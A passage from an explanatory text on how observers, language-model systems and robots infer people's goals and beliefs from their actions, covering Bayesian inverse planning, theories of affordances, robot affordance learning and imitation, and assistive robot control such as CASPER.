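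|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is whatever the latest step approached | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model because an alien's latest step usually pointed towards its likely goal. The rule's largest errors came in the animations where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was not. Those errors are the strongest evidence that people were considering the whole route and the alternatives to it, but such animations were a small part of the experiment.

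In some ways, the correlations also overstate how well the method works. Baker and colleagues chose the values of β that best matched people's ratings, and they averaged those ratings across participants, which can hide individual differences. They also gave participants a complete list of destinations, much as the bottle studies offered only "drink" and "pour", and told them that aliens could not walk through walls.

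The model with one fixed goal could not represent an alien that changed its mind, so it could only account for a change of direction as a mistake. It fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, compared with 2 for the model that allowed goals to change. An observer who does not consider the correct explanation may therefore conclude that a sensible agent is erratic.

### What the agent believed

In the maze models, the aliens could see everything, but people often can't. For example, a guest might reach for an empty cup because she thinks there is tea in it.

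Suppose the observer can see that the cup is empty and, before the reach, thinks drinking and clearing are equally likely. If the guest wants to drink, she has an 80% chance of reaching for a cup she believes has tea in it, but only a 5% chance of reaching for one she believes is empty. If she is clearing the table, she has a 50% chance of reaching for the cup whatever she believes about it.

If an observer assumes the guest knows the cup is empty, the probability that the guest wants to drink is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. But if the cup is opaque, the observer might think there is a 50% chance that the guest believes there is tea in it. The probability that a guest who wants to drink would reach for the cup is then 42.5%, halfway between 5% and 80%, and the probability that she wants to drink rises to about 46%.

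To do this systematically, the observer considers each combination of a belief and a goal:

P(belief, goal | action, state) is proportional to P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief | state) × P(goal)

The first term on the right comes from the noisy-rational rule, but the agent now chooses based on what she believes about the world. The second is the probability that she would have that belief, which depends partly on what she could see. To find the probability of a goal, the observer adds up the results for every belief the agent might have. The observer can also use a known goal to infer a belief. If she learns that the guest wanted to drink, she can be 94% sure that the guest thought there was tea in the cup.

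In 2017, Baker, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Jara-Ettinger tested this kind of joint inference using animations of a student looking for lunch among food trucks. In one, the student walks past a Korean truck to see what is parked behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't there. The researchers' model produced the same inference, and across the animations its inferences closely matched people's ratings, especially of what the student wanted.

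### Goals that nobody listed

None of these calculations can identify a goal that is missing from the list, such as the guest's refill. The lamp calculation also leaves out the researchers' real aim, which was to find out whether infants would copy the head touch. Adding "something else" to the list does not help much, because the observer can't calculate what a person with an unspecified goal would do.

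Some newer systems use language models to generate the missing possibilities. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about what people in a story or video want or believe. A language model generates possible goals and beliefs and estimates the probability of each step, such as a person with a certain belief taking a certain action. The system then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

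AutoToM also selects which mental states to include. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. She starts arranging them into a bouquet. The system initially includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya has observed and what she believes, and gives a 50% chance that she thinks they are fresh. Because this is so uncertain, it adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't choose roses she believed were damaged, so Kavya probably thinks they are fresh. If an answer is still uncertain after such additions, AutoToM uses earlier events as well.

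Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM with GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, on five sets of questions. It answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o on its own. The improvement was largest on MMToM-QA, a set with long descriptions of people's behaviour, where the score rose from 44% to 75.5%. On the short stories in BigToM, it rose only from 82.4% to 86.9%. Newer language models are much more capable, so the method might improve their scores less.

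AutoToM sometimes suggested irrelevant possibilities, misjudged probabilities when several possibilities were similar, or left out a mental state that mattered. The last error may be hard for it to correct, because it stops once its answer is certain enough, even if the answer is wrong. In the teacup example, the observer who ignored the guest's beliefs was 91% sure that the guest was clearing the table. With the threshold it used for Kavya's roses, AutoToM would accept an answer this certain without considering the guest's beliefs.

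### From an inferred goal to a robot's plan

The test of a robot's inferred goal is whether the robot can achieve the same thing in a different room. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a system that tries to do this after one to three demonstrations. In the robot experiments, a person performed each task by controlling the robot's arm with a virtual-reality headset. The system turned the recording into a description of the objects and how they moved. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, suggested what the person was trying to do.

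Each suggestion is a short computer program that lists goals, their order and any constraints, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". Because the program refers to kinds of object rather than particular positions, the robot can apply it to a new scene. A planner then scores the program by checking whether the demonstration satisfies it and comparing what the person did with other ways of achieving the same result. If someone takes a detour when a direct route was available, the detour was probably part of the task. The vision-language model uses the scores to suggest improved programs.

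The scoring also favours specific explanations. Suppose a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. If only one in ten sensible ways of moving it there keeps it upright, then "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" makes the demonstration ten times as likely as "put the mug on the coaster" does. Favouring the specific goal is useful when the mug contains tea that could spill. But the person may just carry mugs upright out of habit, which the robot could mistake for a requirement. Demonstrations in varied scenes would help the robot discount behaviour that happened to result from one scene's layout, but would help less with habits that persist across scenes.

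Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on tasks that involved moving coloured shapes in a simulated two-dimensional world. When the tasks were about where and in what order to move the shapes, the system succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the same kind of model suggested programs without the planner's scores. When the tasks also involved conditions or counting, it succeeded in only 24%, compared with 14% without the scores. People who watched the demonstrations also made mistakes, but their first answer was correct more often than the system's. The system matched them when it was allowed five answers.

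The real-robot test covered only four tasks. The system inferred the right program for three of them, whether it had one demonstration or three. After three demonstrations, its plans achieved the person's goal in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. Some attempts failed even with the right program because the planner could not find a way to carry it out in a cluttered scene. The robot also missed or dropped objects, but those errors don't show whether the system had inferred the task correctly.

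The vision-language model can suggest goals that the researchers did not think of, but the planner can only evaluate them using the actions it has available. In these experiments, the robot could pick things up, move them and put them down. If a person lifts a bowl over an obstacle when they could have slid it along the table, a planner that cannot slide objects does not consider that alternative, so it may miss evidence that the person wanted to keep the bowl off the table. The system also keeps only the most probable explanation at the end, so it acts in the same way whether the second most probable was almost as likely or much less likely.

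### What a click is for

Recordings of people using computers raise the same problem. The same click on a hotel's calendar could come from someone who wants to book a room, compare prices or find out whether the hotel is full on the weekend of a rival's conference. A program could list these goals, estimate how likely the click would be under each, and update its estimates as the person continues. Choosing dates would barely help distinguish these goals, but entering a card number would strongly suggest booking.

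A screen recording shows more of the options that a person passed over than a video of a tea table does. Clicking "cancel booking" is stronger evidence that someone wants to cancel if the page also has a "view refund terms" button than if the terms appear only on the cancellation page. But the recording doesn't show whether the person noticed both buttons, or whether they could have phoned the hotel instead.

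An observer can also infer the wrong goal by considering options that the person did not know about. For example, someone might copy a column of figures into a spreadsheet one cell at a time when a single command would copy the whole column. An observer who assumes the person knows the command will look for a goal that makes the slow method worthwhile, such as checking each figure. But if the person has never heard of the command, the slow method is the best one they know, and using it is no evidence that they are checking anything.

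## Affordances and how robots learn them

To work out why someone lifted a bowl over an obstacle, an observer needs to know whether the person could have slid it instead. Psychologists and roboticists call such possibilities for action affordances. A cup affords grasping to most adults, and a sturdy table affords sitting as well as serving tea. An observer who knows which actions the objects in a room afford a particular person knows which intentions are worth considering.

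The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" in the 1960s. In his best-known definition, from 1979, affordances are what an environment "offers the animal", whether helpful or harmful. As Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) explain in *To afford or not to afford*, Gibson was arguing against the prevailing view of perception, in which people register an object's shape and colour and then calculate what they could do with it. He thought people could see directly that a surface would support them or that a stone was small enough to throw.

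What people can do with an object depends on their bodies as well as the object. In 1984, William Warren showed that people judge whether they can climb a step by its height relative to their leg length. The same step can therefore be climbable for an adult but not for a toddler.

### What kind of thing an affordance is

Gibson called an affordance "equally a fact of the environment and a fact of behavior", and his successors disagreed about what that meant. Michael Turvey treated affordances as properties of the environment, comparable to the solubility of salt. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar, though it dissolves only when it meets water. Stairs are likewise climbable even before someone with the matching ability comes along to climb them. On this view, the stairs already have the affordance, and the context determines whether anyone can use it.

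Thomas Stoffregen objected that someone who perceived only a property of the stairs would learn nothing about themselves and would still have to work out whether they could climb them, which is the kind of calculation Gibson wanted to do without. Stoffregen therefore assigned affordances to the animal and its environment together. Anthony Chemero agreed that affordances don't belong to the environment alone, and defined them as relations between an organism's abilities and features of its environment. By abilities he meant general capabilities shaped by evolution or individual development, rather than bodily measurements such as leg length. If two guests are the same height but one has a broken wrist, a full teapot may afford pouring only to the other.

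Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), and he was mainly interested in what people notice. He later wrote that designers care more about the actions users think are possible than about those that actually are, and he proposed calling the former "perceived affordances" to avoid confusion. A door with a pull handle that opens only when pushed affords pushing in Gibson's sense, but most people will pull it. For Norman, the relevant context includes labels, habits and the shape of the handle.

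Norman's sense of affordance is often the useful one for interpreting behaviour. Someone tugging at the door hasn't rejected the alternative, just as the spreadsheet user hasn't rejected a faster command they have never heard of. But predicting whether the door will open requires the other accounts.

An affordance in Gibson's sense doesn't depend on what the agent wants. The cup is still graspable when the guest isn't thirsty. The psychologist Ulric Neisser also pointed out that every natural object has an infinite number of affordances. A guest could use the cup to drink, trap a wasp or hold down a napkin, or could slip it into a coat pocket, though the host would object. A list of affordances therefore rules out intentions that the agent couldn't carry out, but leaves many others.

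### Putting affordances into a form a robot can use

Şahin and colleagues thought much of the argument came from people switching between perspectives without saying so. They imagined a robot dog with a ball, watched by a person the dog cannot see. One could describe what the dog can do with the ball, what the ball offers to dogs and people, or what the person can predict about the dog and the ball together. A robot needs the dog's perspective to decide what to do, and the person's perspective to understand what another agent is doing.

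For the dog's perspective, they wrote an affordance as:

(effect, (entity, behaviour))

The entity is the object or situation as the robot's sensors register it. The behaviour is one of the robot's control routines, and the effect is the change the robot perceives after running that routine. If a robot lifts a black can, it might record "(lifted, (black can, lift with right hand))".

The robot can't predict anything from that record alone, because it describes a single event. Suppose the robot then lifts a blue can with the same hand. It can merge the two records into one about cans of any colour, and so expect to be able to lift a green can too. It can also group behaviours that have the same effect. If either hand will lift a can, a robot whose right hand is full can use its left. Sometimes a whole combination of object and behaviour can replace another, as when walking along a road and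 swimming across a river both get the agent to the other side. Because each record links an effect to the ways of producing it, the robot can look up how to achieve a particular effect.

Şahin and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem. When the robot lifts the blue can, its camera registers a blue blob rising, and when it lifts a red can, the blob is red. To merge the records, the robot must treat the two effects as the same. But it doesn't yet know that colour makes no difference to lifting, because that is one of the things it is trying to learn. Şahin and colleagues left open how a robot should find the properties that the members of a group share.

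To describe an affordance from the observer's perspective, they added the agent:

(effect, (agent, (entity, behaviour)))

This addition matters for inferring intentions. Suppose a toddler picks up an empty cup from the edge of a table and leaves a full one at the back. An adult who judges his options by her own reach might conclude that he doesn't want a drink. If she considers what the table affords a toddler, she will realise that he couldn't reach the full cup.

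### A robot that learns by grasping, tapping and touching

Some early robots learned affordances separately for each object. In 2003, Fitzpatrick and colleagues had a robot push and poke four objects with its arm and record how they moved. The robot learned that a toy car rolls along its length and a bottle rolls at right angles to its length. But it didn't connect these facts to what the objects looked like, so it couldn't predict how a new object would move.

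In *Learning Object Affordances* (2008), Montesano, Lopes and colleagues developed a method that does make this connection. They describe it at greater length in a later chapter, *A computational model of object affordances*. Their robot, Baltazar, had a humanoid torso with one arm and two cameras, and could grasp, tap or touch an object. The objects were boxes and balls in four colours and three sizes, placed on a white table.

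In each of 300 trials, the robot approached an object and carried out a randomly chosen action, without being told whether it had succeeded. It recorded the object's colour, shape and size beforehand. Afterwards, it recorded how fast the object and its own hand had moved, how they had moved relative to each other, and how long they had been in contact. A clustering algorithm sorted these measurements into categories, such as small, medium and big velocities.

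The robot then used the records to build a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each variable is a node, and arrows lead from some variables to others whose probabilities depend on them. The variables that have arrows leading to a given node are called its parents. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one term for each variable:

P(Y₁, …, Yₙ) = P(Y₁ | parents of Y₁) × … × P(Yₙ | parents of Yₙ)

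For example, if an object's speed depends only on the action and the object's shape and size, the network needs the probability of each speed for every combination of those three. It doesn't need separate probabilities for blue and yellow balls.

The robot had to learn the arrows as well as the probabilities. Bayes' rule can be used to compare possible diagrams, because a diagram is more probable if it makes the 300 records more likely. But with eight variables, there are more than 780 billion ways to draw the arrows without creating a loop. The researchers therefore took 5,000 samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves from one diagram to another and samples the more probable ones more often.

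The resulting network treated colour as irrelevant and linked shape and size to how objects moved and how long the hand touched them. *Affordances, development and imitation* reported much the same pattern in an earlier version of the experiment, in which Baltazar could only grasp and tap. In the version with three actions, the network improved very little after about 100 trials.

Choosing its own actions helped Baltazar separate causes from coincidences, because it could try each action on each kind of object. A robot that just watched people might see them tap only balls and grasp only boxes, and would then be unable to tell whether the balls rolled because of their shape or because of the tap.

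### Three questions for one network

After learning the network, the robot can fill in whichever variables it doesn't know from the ones it does. In one test, the desired effect was for an object to move fast and end up at a medium distance from the hand. The network gave these probabilities of producing it:

| Object | Grasp | Tap | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big blue ball | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
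| Small yellow box | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

To predict an effect, the robot looks up a known action and object. For example, tapping the ball has a 20% chance of producing this effect. To select an action, the robot compares all six combinations and chooses the most promising, as Baltazar did when it tapped the ball, though even the best option may fail most of the time.

The robot can also use the probabilities to recognise an action. Suppose it sees the ball move in this way and initially considers grasping, tapping and touching equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a tap is:

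(0.20 × ⅓) / (0.00 × ⅓ + 0.20 × ⅓ + 0.00 × ⅓) = 1

The robot can be practically certain that it saw a tap, even though a tap has this effect only one time in five, because the other actions almost never have it.

Other effects are harder to interpret. In an invented example, a box moves only slightly after 40% of taps and 80% of touches. If tapping and touching are the only possible actions and are equally likely beforehand, a slight movement makes the probability of a touch 67%. Suppose the hand also stays on the box for a long time, which happens in 10% of taps and 90% of touches, regardless of how the box moves. Multiplying the probabilities of the two observations gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for tapping and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for touching, so the probability of a touch rises to about 95%.

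Baltazar's results show the same benefit from contact information. To test recognition, Montesano and colleagues repeatedly set one trial aside, built a network from the others, and used it to identify the action in that trial. The network was right more than 85% of the time without contact information and 98% with it. Most of the errors without contact information came from touches and taps of boxes, which look very similar.

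The robot can feel contact only through its own hand, so it has no touch information when it watches someone else. It also sees the other person's movements from a different angle than its own. It misidentified 10% to 15% of the actions it watched people perform.

Even when the network correctly identifies a tap, it has no variable for why the person tapped the ball, which could be to get rid of it, to start a game or to see what it would do. Montesano and colleagues later combined the network with a method for inferring a demonstrator's task, so that the robot could imitate people.

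The network also describes only one object at a time, so it can't predict that a tapped ball will stop against the object next to it. And the robot can learn only what objects afford its own body and actions. In an experiment on how high to hold the hand when grasping, big objects never produced a long contact, because Baltazar couldn't close its hand around them. A person with larger hands might grasp them easily. If Baltazar judged that person's options by its own experience, it would make the same mistake as the adult with the toddler.

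### Finding affordances in pictures

Learning by trial and error is slow. Baltazar needed at least 100 trials to learn about two shapes on an uncluttered table, and a kitchen contains hundreds of kinds of object. Many researchers therefore trained neural networks to find affordances in images. People marked the parts of pictured objects suited to uses such as grasping or cutting, and the networks learned to mark new images the same way. Some networks produced masks, which outline a region, while others produced heatmaps, which show how suitable each point is.

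These networks could respond to objects that no robot had touched, but they could recognise only the uses on a fixed list. Kong, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *AffordVLA* that the early methods were useful in limited settings but difficult to build into a robot that has to keep adjusting its movements. A fixed map also does little to help a robot choose between affordances. A map of a knife might show that the handle is for grasping and the blade for cutting, but not which part matters for the task.

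In 2022, researchers began combining affordances with language models, which could interpret requests that nobody had anticipated. *Context-Dependent Affordance Computation in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) reviews several of these systems. In SayCan, a language model estimated how useful each of a robot's skills would be for a request, while an affordance function estimated whether the robot could use that skill in its current situation. Fetching a sponge would score well for a spill only if there was a sponge to fetch. RT-Affordance, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, used affordances as an intermediate step between the instruction and the movement. It succeeded in 69% of attempts at some difficult manipulation tasks, compared with 15% for a system that went straight from the instruction to the movement.

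### Letting the task choose the part

In newer systems, the instruction determines which part of an object the robot should attend to. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AFUN*, describe a model that takes a colour image, the distance to each point in it, and a short task description. It marks the region where the robot should make contact, then predicts the path that this part of the object should follow. The path is necessary because two tasks can share a region. Opening and closing a drawer both involve the handle, but move it in opposite directions.

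To train AFUN, Wang and colleagues collected about 321,000 videos of people and robots handling objects, including simulations and scans of real rooms. They divided the videos into more than 1.2 million actions, then used automatic filters and manual checks to reduce these to 59,867 usable examples. Earlier datasets had often recorded the path of the hand, but they tracked the object because the hand's path includes the reach towards it, which isn't part of how an object such as a drawer moves.

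The researchers scored each of AFUN's regions by dividing the area it shared with the correct region by the total area the two covered. Across eight test sets, AFUN averaged 69.3 out of 100, and the best competing system averaged 45.4. For two regions of equal size, those scores would mean that about 82% and 62% of each region overlapped with the other. Part of the improvement may come from AFUN's larger and more varied training data. The researchers also used AFUN to guide a real robot without training AFUN further for that robot's body.

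AffordVLA addresses the same problem in vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. Kong and colleagues found that these models often spread their attention across whole objects and the background. A robot might recognise a frying pan but grasp it by the body instead of the handle.

During training, a separate "teacher" system helps AffordVLA focus on the relevant part of an image. For an instruction to hammer a nail, a vision-language model might produce the phrase "hammer handle" or "hammer head", depending on the stage of the task. An image model then uses the phrase to produce a set of numbers representing that part of the image. The researchers train AffordVLA to make its internal representation of the image more like the teacher's. They remove the teacher after training so it doesn't slow the robot down. On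 RoboTwin, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, AffordVLA beat the previous best system by 20.5% in the easy setting and 12.8% in the hard one.

AFUN and AffordVLA are given the task, whereas an observer has to infer it from the person's behaviour. The observer could give a model like AFUN each task the person might be attempting, then check which predicted region best matches where the person's hand went. This would help if the candidate tasks involved different parts of the object. But someone who picks up a knife by the handle may be about to slice bread, wash the knife or put it in a drawer, and the model might predict the same region for all three tasks. The model would also have to estimate how often people with each intention touch each part, because Bayes' rule requires these probabilities and a region alone doesn't provide them.

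### Do different descriptions mean different understanding?

Farzulla examined how much a vision-language model's description of a scene changes when the model adopts a different role. In the original experiment, Qwen-VL 30B identified important objects in 479 everyday photographs from COCO, a public image collection, and described what the objects could be used for. It did this in seven roles: a neutral observer, a chef, a security professional, a four-year-old child, a wheelchair user, someone with 30 seconds to survive an emergency, and someone relaxing.

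Farzulla compared the resulting 3,213 descriptions using the same kind of overlap score as Wang and colleagues, but with words instead of areas. The score is the number of distinct words that two descriptions share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average was only 0.095 for descriptions of the same photograph in different roles, and 0.119 for the names of the objects. Farzulla originally concluded that more than 90% of the description of a scene depended on context.

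A September 2026 revision withdraws that conclusion. A word-overlap score can be low even when the meaning hardly changes. Suppose a model describes the same object as a "knife for chopping vegetables" in one role and a "blade suitable for cutting" in another. The descriptions share one word out of seven, so they score about 0.14, although both describe a sharp cutting tool. The score also counted the object names "table" and "dining table" as different objects.

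The original analysis also included 363 descriptions that listed no objects. An empty list has no overlap with any list that contains an object, so these descriptions lowered the average overlap. Many of them probably came from the chef role, in which the model named 477 objects in total, compared with 1,181 to 1,533 in each of the other roles. A chef may have nothing to list for a photograph of a zebra, which would show that the question didn't suit the picture but reveal little about how the model interpreted the zebra.

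Farzulla tried to rule out random variation by repeating the requests with different random seeds and settings. Descriptions varied less within a role than between roles. But the model was also given different instructions about what to look for in each role, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the role.

The revised experiment gives the model the same task in every role. The model must name exactly three clearly visible objects, in order of relevance to the role, and give one physically plausible use for each, choosing an ordinary use if none is specific to the role. Farzulla tested four roles (neutral observer, chef, security professional and wheelchair user) with two wordings of the instructions. Comparing the answers can show whether changing the role alters them more than rewording the instructions or asking again does.

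In two newer test runs, Qwen3.5-9B and a version of an older model called LLaVA each received 768 requests. Qwen returned an empty list only eight times, and LLaVA never did. The models and instructions both differed from those in the original experiment, but the result suggests that a model playing a chef will usually report something if the instructions allow it to mention ordinary uses.

The revision also drops other claims from the original. Farzulla had described two patterns in the answers as a "Culinary Manifold" and an "Access Axis", and had treated their independence as a finding. The statistical method forces the patterns to be mathematically independent, so their independence was not evidence of how the model organises affordances. Farzulla also removed a comparison with people's descriptions of photographs, because those people had done a different task.

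Even with matched instructions, answers could differ between roles for two reasons. The role might change which uses the model assigns to an object, or only which objects it mentions. A person asked to answer as a chef would probably name the stove before the sofa, but would still know that people can sit on sofas. One test would be to ask the model directly about the sofa in each role. If it always answers that people can sit there, the role has changed what it mentions but not that piece of knowledge.

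Farzulla had also proposed that these models work out what a scene is useful for before working out its geometry, and that robots should do the same. The revision no longer presents either idea as a finding, because a model's answers don't show the order of its internal steps and no robot acted on any of the descriptions.

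## Using affordances to interpret a demonstration

When a robot watches a person, knowing the affordances of the objects on the table lets it rule out actions the person couldn't be carrying out. It can also infer what the person did from what happened to an object. The robot can't determine from either step which of the remaining possibilities the person wanted.

Suppose an observer thinks a guest reaching across the tea table is equally likely to be about to drink, pour or stir. If the teapot is empty and the guest knows it, the observer can rule out pouring, and the probabilities of drinking and stirring each rise from a third to a half. They remain equal because the guest's ability to do either is no reason to think she prefers one.

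### Teaching a robot to sort objects

In *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2007) taught Baltazar, the robot from the affordance experiments, to play a recycling game. Two slots in front of it could each hold a large ball, a small ball or a box. The aim was to drop boxes into a container, tap small balls off the table and touch large balls, which Baltazar couldn't handle well. Whenever it touched a large ball, a person took the ball away.

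Baltazar interpreted a demonstration by using its affordance network to infer the person's most probable action from each effect it observed. This produced a list of pairs, each containing what was in the slots and the inferred action.

The robot also needed a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Of the game's 17 states, 16 were combinations of objects and empty slots, and one was for actions that went wrong. The affordance network contained much of the necessary information, but a person had to convert it into a model of this game. In that model, grasping a box emptied its slot 55% of the time, and tapping a small ball did so 64% of the time. Like the network, the model treated each object as if it were alone on the table.

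Baltazar then inferred a reward function using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This method compares many reward functions and scores each action under each of them:

Q(x, a) = r(x) + γ × Σ P(y | x, a) × V(y)

Here, r(x) is the reward for the current state x, and P(y | x, a) is the transition model's probability that action a leads to state y. V(y) is the total reward the robot could expect from y onwards if it always chose the best action. Σ adds up the results for all possible next states, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The noisy-rational rule turns these scores into a probability for each demonstrated action, and multiplying those probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole demonstration. Baltazar kept the most probable reward function and worked out the policy that would earn the most reward.

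A single slot with a box in it shows how the evidence builds up. One reward function gives a point for an empty slot, and another gives the same reward whatever happens. If we count only the next state and leave out γ, a grasp scores 0.55 under the first function, while a tap or touch scores zero. If β is 5, a person with the first reward function will grasp the box 89% of the time, and a person with the second will grasp it 33% of the time. Each grasp therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first function by about 2.7, and three grasps multiply them by about 19.

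Baltazar recovered the best policy from a correct demonstration, and also from one with a gap and a mistake. The second demonstration didn't include the case where the left slot was empty and the right one held a large ball, but the robot inferred that it should touch the ball. When both slots held large balls, the demonstration wrongly showed a grasp, and the robot chose a touch instead. A robot that only copied what it saw would have had no action to copy in the first case and would have chosen the grasp in the second.

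### When the robot misreads an action

To test how much Baltazar's mistakes in recognising people's actions mattered, Lopes and colleagues ran 100 trials at each of several error rates. Each trial contained 45 pairs of states and actions, enough to show the whole policy three times. When up to 15% of the actions were wrong, the highest error rate in Baltazar's own recognition, only about 1% of the actions in the learned policy were wrong.

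The example with one box suggests why. If the robot mistakes one of ten grasps for a touch, the odds still favour the first reward function by more than a thousand to one. But repetition helps only if the robot makes different mistakes each time. If it always mistook a grasp of a box for a touch, more demonstrations would make it more confident in the wrong reward function.

The recycling game may also have left out Baltazar's hardest cases, touches and taps of boxes, since a correct demonstration includes neither.

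Even when Baltazar learned the right policy, it may not have learned the goal of the game. In its transition model, only a grasp removes a box, only a tap removes a small ball and only a touch removes a large one, so an agent trying only to empty the slots would treat each object as the demonstrator did. Given a broom, that agent could sweep everything onto the floor, but an agent trying to recycle would still put the boxes in the container.

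### The same effect from a different movement

Baltazar matched the effects of the person's actions, so it didn't need to move its arm in the same way. Copying a movement can produce the wrong effect even when two bodies are alike. Saponaro, Jamone and colleagues observe in *Interactive Robot Learning of Gestures, Language and Affordances* (2017) that when a person and a robot face each other across a table, the person's pull is a push from the robot's side. If the person pulls a cup towards himself and the robot copies the pull, the cup ends up in front of the robot. The robot has to push the cup to put it in front of the person.

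The hand's movement still helps identify which action the person performed. Saponaro and colleagues proposed multiplying each action's probability given the hand's path by its probability given the object and the effect. Suppose the path makes a tap 60% likely and a touch 40%, while the ball's speed makes a tap 90% likely and a touch 10%. The products are 0.54 and 0.04, so a tap is about 93% likely (0.54/0.58). This calculation assumes that the two sources provide independent information.

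A later version, *Beyond the Self* (2019), explained how a robot could use effects to learn unfamiliar human gestures. If a person does something unfamiliar to a ball and it shoots away, the robot can infer that the gesture was probably a tap and use the gesture as a training example of tapping. For this to work, the same action on the same kind of object must have the same effect whoever performs it.

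A robot can't always grasp the same parts of an object that a person can. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people correctly marked the parts of objects that a hand could wrap around, but some of those parts were too wide for a two-fingered gripper, though a wider gripper could hold them.

In *Cross-Embodied Affordance Transfer through Learning Affordance Equivalences*, Aktas, Nagai and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to identify which actions by different robots have the same effect. If one robot moves a block by pushing it and another moves it by pulling, the two actions are equivalent for that block and effect. The network converts the effect, each robot's movements and an image of the object into sets of numbers. During training, it mixes these sets in random proportions and learns to reconstruct the originals from the mixture. The trained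 network can then fill in a missing part, such as the movement a robot needs to produce a given effect.

In one simulation, two robots tried to grasp ten objects. Both could grasp the five smaller ones, but only the robot with the larger hand could grasp the others, so the network learned that the robots' grasps were equivalent only for the smaller objects. In another, the network learned how various objects moved when two robots pushed them. Given only one robot's push of a cone, it could then predict the effect of the other robot's push if its earlier training had included objects that behaved similarly, but not if it had trained only on a sphere.

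One of these robots could push an object with either its closed fingers or its palm, with the same result. When Aktas and colleagues asked for this robot's movement without specifying which push they wanted, the network produced a movement that didn't match either. Its output also showed high uncertainty, which the robot could use as a sign not to try the movement. Similarly, if a robot is unsure whether a person meant to hand a cup to a guest or put it in the sink, a movement halfway between the two might drop the cup on the floor.

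Aktas and colleagues also tested imitation with a real robot arm. A person pushed an object to a new position, and the network received the object's final position and an image of the object. The network then generated a push for the robot to carry out after someone had returned the object to its starting point.

Newer systems apply the same principle to human demonstrations. *A4A* (2026) trains robots on how points on objects and tools move, on the grounds that this motion transfers between different bodies better than the commands that produce it. *ART* (2026) converts the places where people hold objects into contact points for a two-fingered gripper. It succeeded in 86.5% of 480 real-robot trials, the best result of the methods tested.

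Sometimes, though, the demonstrator means to teach the movement itself. A robot that matched only the effect of Meltzoff's lamp demonstration would turn on the light with its gripper. If the adult was showing a new way to use her head, the robot would not have learned what she meant to teach.

### Predicting the next few seconds

A person who has picked up a coffee mug might be about to drink from it, so a robot can predict that the mug will move towards the person's mouth. *Anticipating Human Activities using Object Affordances for Reactive Robotic Response* (Koppula and Saxena, 2013) describes a system that makes predictions in this way. The system first divides a video into short activities, such as reaching and drinking, and estimates what each object is for during each activity. It then generates many possible futures, each with a next activity, a use for each object, and possible destinations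 and paths for the objects. As the person moves, the system gives more weight to the futures that fit its observations.

Koppula and Saxena tested the system on 120 videos of everyday activities, such as microwaving food and taking medicine. They counted a prediction as correct if any of the system's top three guesses happened. For people who weren't in the training data, its predictions were correct 75.4% of the time at one second ahead, 69.2% at three seconds and 58.1% at ten.

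*Anticipating Human Activities for Reactive Robotic Response* describes a test in which a robot had to refill people's glasses, but wait if it anticipated that someone was about to use theirs. It chose correctly between pouring and waiting for 85% of 40 instructions. The robot already knew that it should refill the glasses, so it only had to predict when pouring would get in the way.

The robot in an earlier paper, *Learning Human Activities and Object Affordances from RGB-D Videos* (Koppula, Gupta and Saxena, 2012), also relied on instructions for its goal. It could infer that an object was movable or drinkable from how people used it, but the robot cleared the table only when someone told it to.

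### Helping someone steer a robot

Steering a robot arm with a joystick is slow and tiring, especially for precise tasks such as pouring. If the robot can infer what the user is trying to do, it can offer to finish the task. *CASPER*, a system by Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), combines the user's recent commands to the robot with general information about scenes from a vision-language model.

The model first lists tasks that make sense in the scene. For example, it leaves out placing an object if the gripper is empty. It then uses a series of images of the robot's movement to choose the task the user most likely has in mind. CASPER generates several such answers at once and suggests a task only if enough of them agree. The user can decline and continue steering, or accept with a key press, after which the robot carries out the task using one of eight built-in skills.

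Thirteen people tried CASPER on a robot with two arms and a wheeled base. In the first task, they had to fetch a jar of pasta from a shelf, take it to a table and pour the pasta into a container. The second was to carry a toy through a door and put it in a container in another room. The third involved opening different kinds of door. Liu and colleagues compared CASPER with manual control and two earlier assistance methods, HAT and RBII. HAT chose whichever object the user seemed to be approaching, while RBII used Bayes' rule to combine evidence from the gripper's movements over time.

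| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 seconds |
| Manual control | 76.4% | 256.0 seconds |
| RBII | 45.0% | 253.1 seconds |
| HAT | 40.3% | 248.0 seconds |

The earlier methods could infer only which object a user wanted to grasp, so Liu and colleagues used CASPER to choose the skill for those methods. Users still did worse with the earlier methods than with no help, because they had to correct the methods' mistakes. In one example, the gripper passed close to a box of sweetener, and the earlier methods inferred that the user wanted to pour pasta into the box, while CASPER chose the pan.

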